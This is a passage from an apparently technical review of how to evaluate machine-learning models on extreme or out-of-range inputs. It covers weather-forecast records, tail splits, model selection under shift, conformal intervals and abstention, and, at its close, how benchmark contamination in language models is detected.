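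Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but someone deciding whether to rely on AI warnings would want to know that it accounts for most of the lead. The paper acknowledges that the lead may also be partly an artefact, because ERA5 supplied both the thresholds and the temperatures used to score the forecasts. A physics model whose typical temperatures differ from ERA5's will cross those thresholds too often in some places. Cold records give better evidence of skill on the events that occurred. At the same distance beyond the old record, all four systems did better than the physics ensemble on those readings.

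### Wind and what remains untested

The case for AI is weaker for wind. Only one of the four systems in *Beyond the record* still beat the physics ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS at ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the old record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports a similar weakness for tropical cyclones. FGN and GenCast placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics ensemble but tended to underestimate their peak speed, whereas the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

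Both October papers cover a single year, and neither tests rain, gusts or how long a heatwave lasts. They also compare finished systems without retraining them, so they show which system forecasts local records better, but not whether it can extrapolate. The Dubai storm showed that these are different questions. According to *Beyond the record*, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Wessel and colleagues counted values as records if they exceeded everything up to 2017, so some of those values may not have been new to the model, even locally.

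Repeating the withheld-cyclone experiment with heatwaves and these probabilistic systems would test extrapolation more directly. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team is now testing such models. For heat records in 2022, the evidence already favours the AI ensembles, although their margin depends on the reference data.

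### Rules for scoring a held-out tail

Evaluators should fix the threshold before looking at the test outcomes, and score the tail together with the ordinary test set. In the pool of 10,000 described earlier, the tail test set contains all 1,000 extreme cases, while the ordinary test set contains only 1,000 of the other 9,000, so each ordinary case should count nine times. The threshold-weighted squared error then penalises a model that predicts extreme values for ordinary inputs. For probabilistic forecasts, the software described in *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) computes the threshold-weighted CRPS once the user sets the lower limit to the threshold.

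An evaluator can estimate what an ideal predictor would score. Repeated measurements of the same input give an estimate of the noise. The evaluator can then simulate targets with that much noise, apply the same cut and score the noise-free values as predictions. If they get an R² of −0.71, a model that scores −0.80 is close to the limit. Repeated measurements can't reveal the effect of missing inputs, so the true limit may be lower still.

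When every case has two independent measurements, a better remedy is to use the first to decide which cases belong in the tail and the second for training and scoring. Errors in the first measurement then have no effect on the second. In the normal example, if all the noise is measurement error, the ideal predictor's average shortfall in the tail drops from 0.35 to zero and its squared error returns to 0.2. The training values are also no longer biased low.

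A test on a held-out tail should include baselines that anyone could have used without seeing the tail. One such baseline always predicts the value at the cut. In the normal example, this has a squared error of 0.39 on the top tenth, not far above the ideal predictor's 0.29. The learner with unlimited data, trained only on cases below the cut, has an error above 0.7, so a model that loses to this constant may still have learned something. A simple correction of an existing method, like the one for the physics ensemble, is also worth including.

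If the task is to find the best candidates, the evaluator should measure how well the model ranks them. The evaluator can mix 100 tail cases with 900 ordinary ones, take the model's top 100 predictions and count how many come from the tail. Choosing at random would find about 10, and the ideal predictor in the normal example would find about 68. Underestimating every case by the same amount does not change the count, and a system that predicts the same value for every case does no better than random choice.

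## Tuning and ranking models for extrapolation

A random split can overstate accuracy on novel inputs and still rank the candidate models correctly. If the ranking were reliably correct, a developer who only needs to choose a model could skip the harder tests. The evidence so far is mixed. The four reaction-barrier models ranked the same on every split, but GEM overtook the random forest when Guo and colleagues held out UMAP clusters. On the Merck data, the splits that best predicted later performance were no better than the others for choosing a model.

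### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have long had trouble choosing between models built for new settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method for building such models is incomplete without a rule for selecting one. They compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully applied, did as well as the specialised methods.

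A year later, a large study suggested that the choice might be easy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on both ordinary held-out images and images from a different source. One task was to classify satellite photographs taken several years after the training ones. When the two accuracies were plotted on a stretched scale, the 162 models tested on this task fell almost on a straight line, with an R² of 0.984. Every model was less accurate on the later photographs, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. For models that classified small everyday photographs, changing the settings, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the corresponding line but not off it.

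The same study found exceptions. In one task, models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

Later work found cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. This can happen when models rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the effect by adding wrong labels to images that contained such features. The two accuracies rose together when there were few wrong labels, but when there were many, the models that scored best on familiar data did worst on new data. On satellite images, stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual positive correlation.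 *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects examples from earlier papers, including some whose authors had not remarked on them.

Averaging can hide these reversals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* found coherent groups of examples within widely used test sets for which the line does not hold. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT EECS, gives the example of chest X-ray models that got better at diagnosis overall but worse for patients with an enlarged heart.

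How well ordinary accuracy predicts performance on new inputs also depends on the kind of novelty. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that networks with similar ordinary accuracy could differ drastically in performance on other image collections. On corrupted versions of familiar images, with added noise or altered brightness, ordinary accuracy was the best available predictor.

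### Ten ways of splitting molecules

In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined whether performance on familiar and novel inputs is linearly related in chemistry. They tested 14 models on eight data sets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules, each with a yes-or-no target such as whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme. Three models were classical methods such as the random forest, five were neural networks trained from scratch, and six were pretrained networks.

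They used ten splits designed to produce unfamiliar test molecules, with a random split for comparison. After setting those molecules aside, they divided the rest into training, validation and ordinary test sets, then scored each trained model on both the ordinary and the unfamiliar test molecules. The table gives the correlation between the two AUCs for five of the splits. In the Lo-Hi split, no test molecule shares more than 40% of its substructures with any training molecule.

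| Split | Classical methods | Networks trained from scratch | Pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Scaffold | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Scaffold, ignoring atom and bond types | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| k-means clusters | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Fooladi and colleagues conclude that an ordinary test is good enough for choosing a model when the new molecules are close to the training data, but becomes unreliable as the molecules get further from it.

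The conclusion is plausible, but these correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Each one pools all eight data sets, and some data sets are easier than others. The average ordinary AUC was 0.67 for one and 0.87 or more for another. If an easy data set stays easy under a new split, the pooled correlation will be high even when ordinary test scores don't help identify the best model. Averaging over all the models in each data set removes any information about which model is best, yet the correlation is still 0.99 for scaffold splits and 0.22 for Lo-Hi, both close to the figures in the table.

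A developer works with one data set at a time, and the correlation was less consistent within individual data sets. When the most dissimilar clusters were held out, it was positive for one data set, negligible for another and negative for a third. The models' ordinary scores were also close together within each data set. Among the classical methods, the best and worst AUCs differed by only 0.056 on average, so chance could easily change the ranking.

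Some rankings reverse within a single data set. In predicting whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells, the classical methods averaged 0.91 on the ordinary test and the networks trained from scratch averaged 0.88. On held-out UMAP clusters, the classical methods fell to 0.66 and the networks to 0.70. A developer who chose by the ordinary test would have picked the family of models that scored lower on unfamiliar molecules.

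The study used fixed settings for each type of model, so it bears on choosing between types of model and not on tuning one.

### Smartphones in a mine

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to locate a person in a disused silver mine from smartphone readings of the local magnetic field. To study tuning, they trained 112 configurations, which differed in settings such as network size, learning rate and input variables, under each of three splits. Precision here is the share of a model's predictions for each class that are correct, averaged over 95 classes that each combine a location with a walking direction.

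The last three columns of the table give the rank correlation between configurations' scores on the random split and on the harder one.

| Test data | Median precision | All 112 | 96 without the control | 83 best on the random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 | | | |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| A person and phone absent from training | 0.532 | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.65 |

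The weak positive correlation over all 112 configurations comes entirely from 16 that used only the total strength of the field. Platte and colleagues included these 16 as controls. The controls failed under every split, so any of the splits would have ruled them out. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the ones a developer would choose between, a higher score went with a worse result on a new phone or person.

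The study's overlapping windows and its choice of input variables help explain the reversal. The networks processed the signal in windows, and neighbouring windows shared up to 99.86% of their readings, so a random split put near-copies of most test windows into the training set. Adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the field raised precision by a median of 0.167 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 on a new person. At a second mine, adding orientation also raised precision on the random split and lowered it on the other two tests. Perhaps the way someone held the phone helped the network recognise a particular walk instead of a particular place.

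The two harder tests agreed much better with each other. Their rank correlation was 0.89 over all configurations and 0.82 without the control. This suggests that a developer who can't test on new people might still choose a good configuration by testing on new phones. However, the agreement is partly due to the test design, because the test with a new person also used a new phone.

### Choosing a model for better proteins

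Neither of these studies held out a tail of the target. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that does. The researchers trained 48 versions of a simple neural network on each of several biological tasks and measured how well the networks' ranking on validation data matched their ranking on the final test.

| Task | Rank correlation |
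|---|---|
| Molecular properties, under random, scaffold and deliberately mismatched splits | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Amylase (a starch-digesting enzyme) changed at sites absent from training | 0.01 |
| Protein variants that work better than any in training | −0.10 |

For the last task, the training data came from the worse half of the variants, and every test variant was better than the best of that half. Choosing a model by validation score gave an average rank correlation of 0.320 between predicted and measured values, compared with 0.312 for choosing one of the 48 models at random. The best of the 48 had a squared error about 10% lower than the model chosen by validation. The best models typically had four times the width, twice the learning rate and less regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), so the settings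 that suit interpolation were wrong for this tail.

Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped to improve the choice of model by using measurements of the trained network, which need no extra test data. Adding their measure to the validation score made the choice significantly worse on this task. On the amylase task, the measure favoured collapsed networks, which gave nearly the same output for every variant. These networks had a lower squared error than the models chosen by validation, but they were useless for deciding which variant to make.

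### Tuning on a nearer tail

If ordinary validation can't identify the best model for a tail, an evaluator can cut the data twice, holding out one tail for tuning and another for the final test. Tuning on a single held-out tail would leave no untouched tail for that test. With a pool of 10,000 cases, the sets might be as follows.

| Set | Where it comes from | Cases | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Below the 80th percentile | 6,000 | Fit every candidate |
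| Ordinary validation set | Random cases below the 80th percentile | 1,000 | Choose between candidates |
| Nearer tail | 80th to 90th percentile | 1,000 | Choose between candidates |
| Ordinary test set | Random cases below the 80th percentile | 1,000 | Final comparison, once |
| Outer tail | Above the 90th percentile | 1,000 | Final test, once |

The developer trains every candidate on cases below the 80th percentile and chooses the settings that do best on the two validation sets together. They then retrain with those settings on all 8,000 cases below the 90th percentile that are not in the ordinary test set, and test the resulting model on the outer tail once.

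Models should not be chosen on the nearer tail alone if the target is noisy. In the normal example from the discussion of scoring, all the outcomes in the nearer tail lie between 0.84 and 1.28. A model that always predicts 1.04 has a squared error of 0.016 there, while the ideal predictor has 0.204. Including the ordinary validation cases, each counted eight times because 1,000 of them stand in for 8,000, shows that the constant model is worse.

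The nearer tail is also a milder test than the outer one. For a normally distributed target, the nearer tail's cases lie on average 0.20 standard deviations beyond the training data, compared with 0.47 for the outer tail's cases after retraining. A model that fails only at the larger distance will pass the test on the nearer tail.

Tuning on the nearer tail also cannot detect a change that begins further out. Suppose that in the earlier example of a hundred cases, y = 2x holds only up to x = 90, and y then stays at 180. The developer trains on x = 1 to 80 and tunes on 81 to 90, where the fitted line makes no error and the copier misses by 11 on average. They choose the line and retrain it on everything up to 90. From 91 to 100, the line misses by 11 on average, while the copier would have made no error.

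Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, applied nested tails to a real problem, predicting how long hot plasma will hold its energy. Designers of fusion reactors often need this prediction for machines larger or more powerful than any yet built. The researchers withheld groups of experiments with extreme engineering values. They tuned their models using ordinary validation cases and cases from the edge of the remaining data closest to the withheld group, without using the withheld results.

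Their method fits a simple power law and trains a neural network only to correct it. Without the power law, the same type of network interpolated best but was severely unstable on several withheld groups. With the power law, R² was 0.967 on random test cases and 0.926 on a group defined by five engineering variables together. These results don't separate the benefit of tuning on the edge from that of the power law. The withheld groups also tended to come from particular machines, so they test a change of machine as well as more extreme values.

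A validation set designed to test extrapolation can also lead to a worse choice of model. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a known shape and colour that had never appeared together. Choosing models by ordinary validation usually worked better than choosing them by their accuracy on a single withheld combination, which may have been a poor predictor of accuracy on the others. Even with ordinary validation, the chosen models' accuracy was on average about 9% short of the best available.

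### Repeated looks at one tail

Each time a developer checks a tail and changes the model in response, some information about the tail passes into the model. If a developer tries 50 equally good models whose errors are independent, the top scorer will look about 2.25 standard errors better than it is, by luck alone. If the errors on individual cases have standard deviation s, this overestimate is about 0.07s for a tail of 1,000 cases and 0.22s for a tail of 100. Real models tend to make similar errors on the same cases, so the effect is usually smaller.

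Deliberate corrections do more damage. In the normal example, a developer who looked at the held-out top tenth might add 0.35 to every prediction to cancel the ideal predictor's shortfall there. This fits a parameter to the tail, just as training on it would. As calculated earlier, the change lowers the error in the tail but raises it over all cases.

Statisticians studied this problem for ordinary test sets well before the recent work on extrapolation. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that it often occurs in prediction competitions, where entrants score better on a test set they have checked repeatedly than on one used only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for checking many models against the same held-out data with a guarantee against overfitting.

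Such a guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the held-out data. But a developer who has tuned a model until it does well between the 90th and 100th percentiles knows only that it does well there, and no longer has evidence of how it handles a region it was not tuned for. No number of new cases from the same tail would restore that evidence. This objection applies to the settings that Antoniuk and colleagues chose by tail error in BOOM.

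Reusing a test set may distort the ranking of models less than it distorts their scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* compared eight types of network on five data sets, in 30 runs. When the researchers tuned every network on the test set, the ranking was almost the same as when they tuned every network on validation data, and it was identical on three of the data sets. The order did change when they compared networks tuned on the test set with networks tuned on validation data, and about half of the networks were overtaken on four of the data sets.

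The comparisons in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) use standard test sets rather than tails, but they suggest that if anyone tunes on the tail, every competing model should get the same number of attempts.

### Validation sets for time, place and heat

In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that specifies both the validation set and the test set. Towers around the world measure how much carbon dioxide and water pass between the land and the air. Climate scientists train models on these measurements to estimate the exchange in places without towers. The benchmark uses hourly data collected at 207 sites between 2015 and 2022, with 13 inputs such as air temperature, sunlight and satellite measures of vegetation.

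| Test | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2015 to 2017 | 2018 | The same sites, 2019 to 2022 |
| Place | The remaining sites | 20 random training sites | 40 random sites |
| Temperature | The remaining sites | 20 random training sites | The 40 sites with the highest average temperature |

Fries and colleagues advise against validating on randomly chosen hours, because neighbouring hours at one site are alike. They want the validation set to resemble the final test while leaving enough data for training. Users may substitute their own validation sets, so the benchmark in effect compares each model together with the method used to choose its settings.

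The researchers tried seven methods. The leading four were nearly tied on the time and place tests by the most obvious measure, the error in hourly water loss at a typical site. Larger differences appeared when they averaged the predictions over each week and looked at the sites where a method did badly. The table gives the 90th percentile of the weekly error across sites (or across single years at a site, for the time test), in hundredths of a millimetre of water per hour.

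| Method | Time | Place | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, a network that adjusts for differences in inputs between sites | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary neural network | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Boosted trees | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Group DRO, a network trained to do well on its worst group | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Linear regression | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| The same prediction for every case | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

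Group DRO tied for the best result on later years and was close to the leaders on new sites. On the warmest sites it did worse than a constant prediction, even though it is designed to protect against bad results on any one group. Boosted trees, a standard choice for making these maps, fell from first on new sites to third on the warmest ones. With only 40 test sites, the 90th percentile depends on the worst few, so small differences in the last two columns may not mean much, but Group DRO's failure is too large to dismiss for that reason.

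An evaluator could hardly have foreseen it from the temperature test's validation set. That set consists of random training sites, which are new places but no warmer than the training data as a whole, so it resembles the place test, where Group DRO did well. To apply the logic of nested tails, an evaluator could instead validate on the 20 warmest of the remaining sites. Fries and colleagues leave open whether a better validation set would improve the results. They propose testing strong methods next on newly added towers, which would show whether the benchmark had identified the more reliable methods.

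## Testing error bars and abstention beyond the training range

A system that predicts novel inputs badly can still be useful if its users can tell when not to rely on it. The reaction-barrier networks that De Landsheere and colleagues tested missed extreme barriers by more than 20 kcal/mol on average. A chemist could tolerate these errors if the network gave those predictions an error margin of 40 kcal/mol and familiar ones a margin of 5, or if it made no prediction for the extreme barriers. Accuracy scores can't show whether a system has these safeguards, because two systems with identical predictions can have very different error margins.

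The margins therefore need their own test. The basic measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A system's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the true values.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can attach intervals to any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

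1. Divide the available cases into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit the model on the training part.
3. Compute the model's absolute error on each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort these errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Call this error q.
5. For each new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

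With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. In general,

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any model, though a poor one gets wide intervals. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A random split guarantees exchangeability, which a tail split breaks.

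Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this marginal coverage because the probability is averaged over all the cases that might turn up. Coverage for a particular kind of case may be below 90%.

### When errors triple

Suppose the 99 calibration errors are 1, 2, 3, ..., 99, so q is 90. About 90% of new cases inside the training range will have errors of 90 or less. Suppose also that the errors triple beyond the range, to 3, 6, 9, ..., 297. Only 30 of these 99 are 90 or less, so coverage drops to about 30%. The intervals are equally wide everywhere, so their width doesn't warn the user of the drop.

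Adding some distant cases to the calibration data hardly helps. If one case in ten comes from beyond the range, both in calibration and in use, the guarantee applies again and q rises to about 96. Coverage is then 96% inside the range and 32% outside it, which averages 90% over all cases.

### An engineering benchmark with graded shifts

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (October 2026) tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven public data sets. They tested each method at three levels of difficulty. The easiest is a random split. Under soft shift, cases with high values of one variable, such as temperature, are less likely to go into training, but the training and test data still overlap. Hard shift trains on one side of a cut and tests on the other. The last column below shows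 how much the median method's error grew between the random split and the hard shift.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Training cases under hard shift | Test cases under hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer | 3.6 times |
| Energy | A building's heating load | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 times |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
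| Yacht | Hull resistance | Lower speeds for the hull's length | Higher speeds | 70 times |
| Naval | Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date | 2 times |

The first five are input-tail splits. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within the training range, but their relationship to the target changes.

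The methods include Gaussian processes, whose intervals widen with distance from the training data, and several kinds of neural network and decision tree. Four of the methods are conformal. The researchers repeated every test with five random seeds and tuned the methods on training data only. The table shows average results for seven of the methods.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width under hard shift, as a share of the target's range |
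|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, on boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile regression, on boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| NGBoost, a boosted-tree method | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

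On random splits, all four conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every data set. One of the four can decline to answer. Under hard shift, the other three averaged between 48% and 75% coverage.

The soft-shift averages also hide failures. The neural ensemble covered 91% overall but 81% in its worst subgroup. On three of the data sets the subgroups are bands of the shifted variable, so the worst one is the furthest from the training data.

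### Why the intervals missed

Tree-based methods did worst because their predictions stop changing at the edge of the training data, and so do their intervals. On the Energy data, a quantile random forest and a conformal tree method both predicted a heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%. The true average was 25.4. The intervals from every tree-based method covered only 2% to 4% of cases on Energy and none on Yacht. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it widens the interval by an amount learned from cases where the predictions were good.

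Gaussian processes avoided many misses by giving very wide intervals. On the Naval data, a Gaussian process with default settings covered every hard-shift case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's whole range, so an engineer would learn nothing from them.

The neural ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Intervals like these can still help someone decide which predictions to check first. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), a study of models of the forces between atoms, also notes that an uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still be too small where the model extrapolates.

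Calibration can also fail without any shift. The jet-engine data contain many readings per engine. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration parts, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and the intervals became narrower. As with the brain-wave recordings, all the data from one unit have to go in the same part.

### Declining to answer

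The fourth conformal method, weighted conformal quantile regression, reweights the calibration cases to match the new ones, as described earlier for test cases. It also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If there are 100 calibration cases with a weight of 1 each and the new case has a weight of 6, the new case holds 6/106, or 5.7%, of the total weight. A 95% interval can leave out only 5% of the weight, so it has to include the infinite error. The interval then becomes infinite and the method abstains.

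| Data set | Declined, soft shift | Declined, hard shift | Coverage of the answered cases, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 54% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 76% | 100% | none answered |
| Naval | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Abstention prevented most of the bad intervals, but it also removed nearly all the answers on the five extrapolation data sets. Declining was right there, because the calibration data held no information about errors in the new region. But a rule that declines every input beyond the training range of the shifted variable would have done the same and also avoided the poor answers on Concrete, though it requires knowing which variable matters.

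The abstentions under soft shift were more wasteful, because the training data did overlap with the new cases. Lawal and colleagues traced them to small effective sample sizes in the weighted calibration data. The method abstained often when the effective size was a few dozen cases or fewer, and almost never when it was above 120. Using the exact weights instead of estimates didn't reduce the abstentions.

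The good coverage on jet engines and air quality carries no guarantee, because reweighting can't correct for the changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Other systems abstain when their confidence is low, which works only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur or sensor noise added. On clean pictures, accuracy improved when each model declined the 10% of cases it was least confident about. The gain shrank to zero as the pictures got worse, because the models were confident in many of their errors. Recalibrating confidence on clean pictures made almost no difference on cloudy ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that abstention stopped isolating the easy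 cases as the test data moved further from the training data.

The same problem affects language models. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set abstention thresholds on one data set and applied them to another. The risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the models abstained on almost every input. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, did better with models that choose from a fixed list of options. They trained a separate score to predict errors, partly on data from two shifts unrelated to those in the tests. With this score, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets.

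### Tuning and rescaling on familiar data

Lawal and colleagues also checked whether settings that improved the intervals on validation data improved them on the test data. They scored the intervals on width and misses combined. Gains on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with gains on the random split, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned settings beat the defaults 49% of the time.

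That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Tuning changed the conformal Gaussian process's kernel, which determines how quickly its intervals widen away from the data. Its hard-shift coverage fell from 100% to 54% on Naval and rose from 25% to 72% on Energy. The validation cases came from inside the training range, so tuning on them could not identify which kernel would work beyond it.

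The benchmark did not test whether multiplying a method's intervals by a constant, chosen on familiar data, would restore coverage. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, using eight data sets, five of them also in the benchmark. They held out roughly the top tenth of one input at a time, for 61 inputs, and retrained each method. On five data sets, the rescaled 90% intervals of four methods had coverage between 77% and 94%. Coverage was lower on the other three: 12% to 62% on Energy, 29% to 69% on Naval and 68% to 71% on Yacht.

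These are also the three data sets where errors grew most in the engineering benchmark. Rescaling seems to keep working when a held-out tail is only slightly harder than the training range, and to fail when errors grow severalfold. One method, which combines ten separately trained models, kept 91% coverage on Naval, but it takes so much computation that the researchers could run it on only some of the tests.

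### Uncertainty at the edges of influential inputs

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (January 2026) tests whether BatchEnsemble estimates uncertainty as well as a deep ensemble, which needs more computing resources. Both methods estimate uncertainty partly from disagreement among their members. A deep ensemble trains every network separately, while BatchEnsemble's ten members share most of their weights. The study also compares both methods with a single network and with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied predictions.

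The tail test sets contain roughly equal numbers of ordinary cases and the out-of-range cases described earlier, which have an extreme value of an influential input. The table shows results for California house prices, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A predicted variance of the right size should roughly equal the mean squared error, which is the square of the typical error shown.

| Method | Typical error, random split | Typical error, tail test set | Mean squared error, tail test set | Predicted variance, tail test set |
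|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both ensembles became less certain in the tail, but by more than their errors justified. The single network's variance was less than a sixth of its squared error, yet it had the best calibration scores on this test set, possibly because those scores measure only how often intervals contain the true value, so a large miss counts no more than a small one.

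Half the test set is ordinary, so these figures understate how hard the tail is. If BatchEnsemble's error on the ordinary half stayed at 0.10, its error on the tail half was about 0.24.

On a data set of 442 diabetes patients, neither the errors nor the predicted uncertainty changed much, so extreme inputs apparently did not make prediction harder. In both data sets, the ensembles' errors generally grew as less certain cases were included, even in the tail test sets. Declining to predict the least certain cases would therefore have helped, which was not true for the clouded satellite pictures.

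### What to report

An evaluator should report coverage separately for bands of distance from the training data. In *Directional correlations in nuclear charge-radius model residuals enable extrapolation with calibrated uncertainties* (2026), coverage changed with distance, so the overall figure averaged over cases with different coverage rates. Each band also needs enough cases, because the standard error of a coverage near 90% is about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 6 with 25.

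Interval width should be reported alongside coverage in every band, because a system can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) reports both for a wine data set. Coverage stayed roughly constant as distance increased, while the intervals widened, as a user would want.

If the system can abstain, the evaluator should report the share of cases declined in each band and compute coverage on the rest. The 67% coverage on Concrete, for instance, comes from about eight answered cases per run. Declining a case also has a downside, since someone then has to review it, take a new measurement or use a cautious default.

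These tests work best when the evaluator chooses the held-out cases by the value of an input. If the evaluator chooses them by a noisy target value instead, the selection makes even correct intervals appear too narrow. In the normal example from the discussion of scoring, the ideal predictor's 90% intervals cover only about 82% of the top tenth. Scoring against a second independent measurement, the remedy described there, restores 90% coverage if all the noise is measurement error.

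## Testing language models whose training data cannot be re-split

The splits described so far mostly require training the system on a chosen part of the data. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on much of the public internet. Retraining one costs too much, and many developers don't disclose the data. As Dhar and colleagues note, this makes it hard to distinguish memorization from generalization.

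Many language tasks also have no tail to hold out, because evaluators cannot rank results like a correct answer or a program that passes its tests by value. They therefore use substitutes, such as questions newer than the model, secret questions, harder or longer questions, and puzzles generated on demand.

### Test questions in the training data

All of these substitutes have to deal with contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes. Developers collect web pages that include a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Some add test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

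*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) demonstrates a direct way to detect contamination. The researchers tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, options and reference answer all matched.

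They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval programming problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

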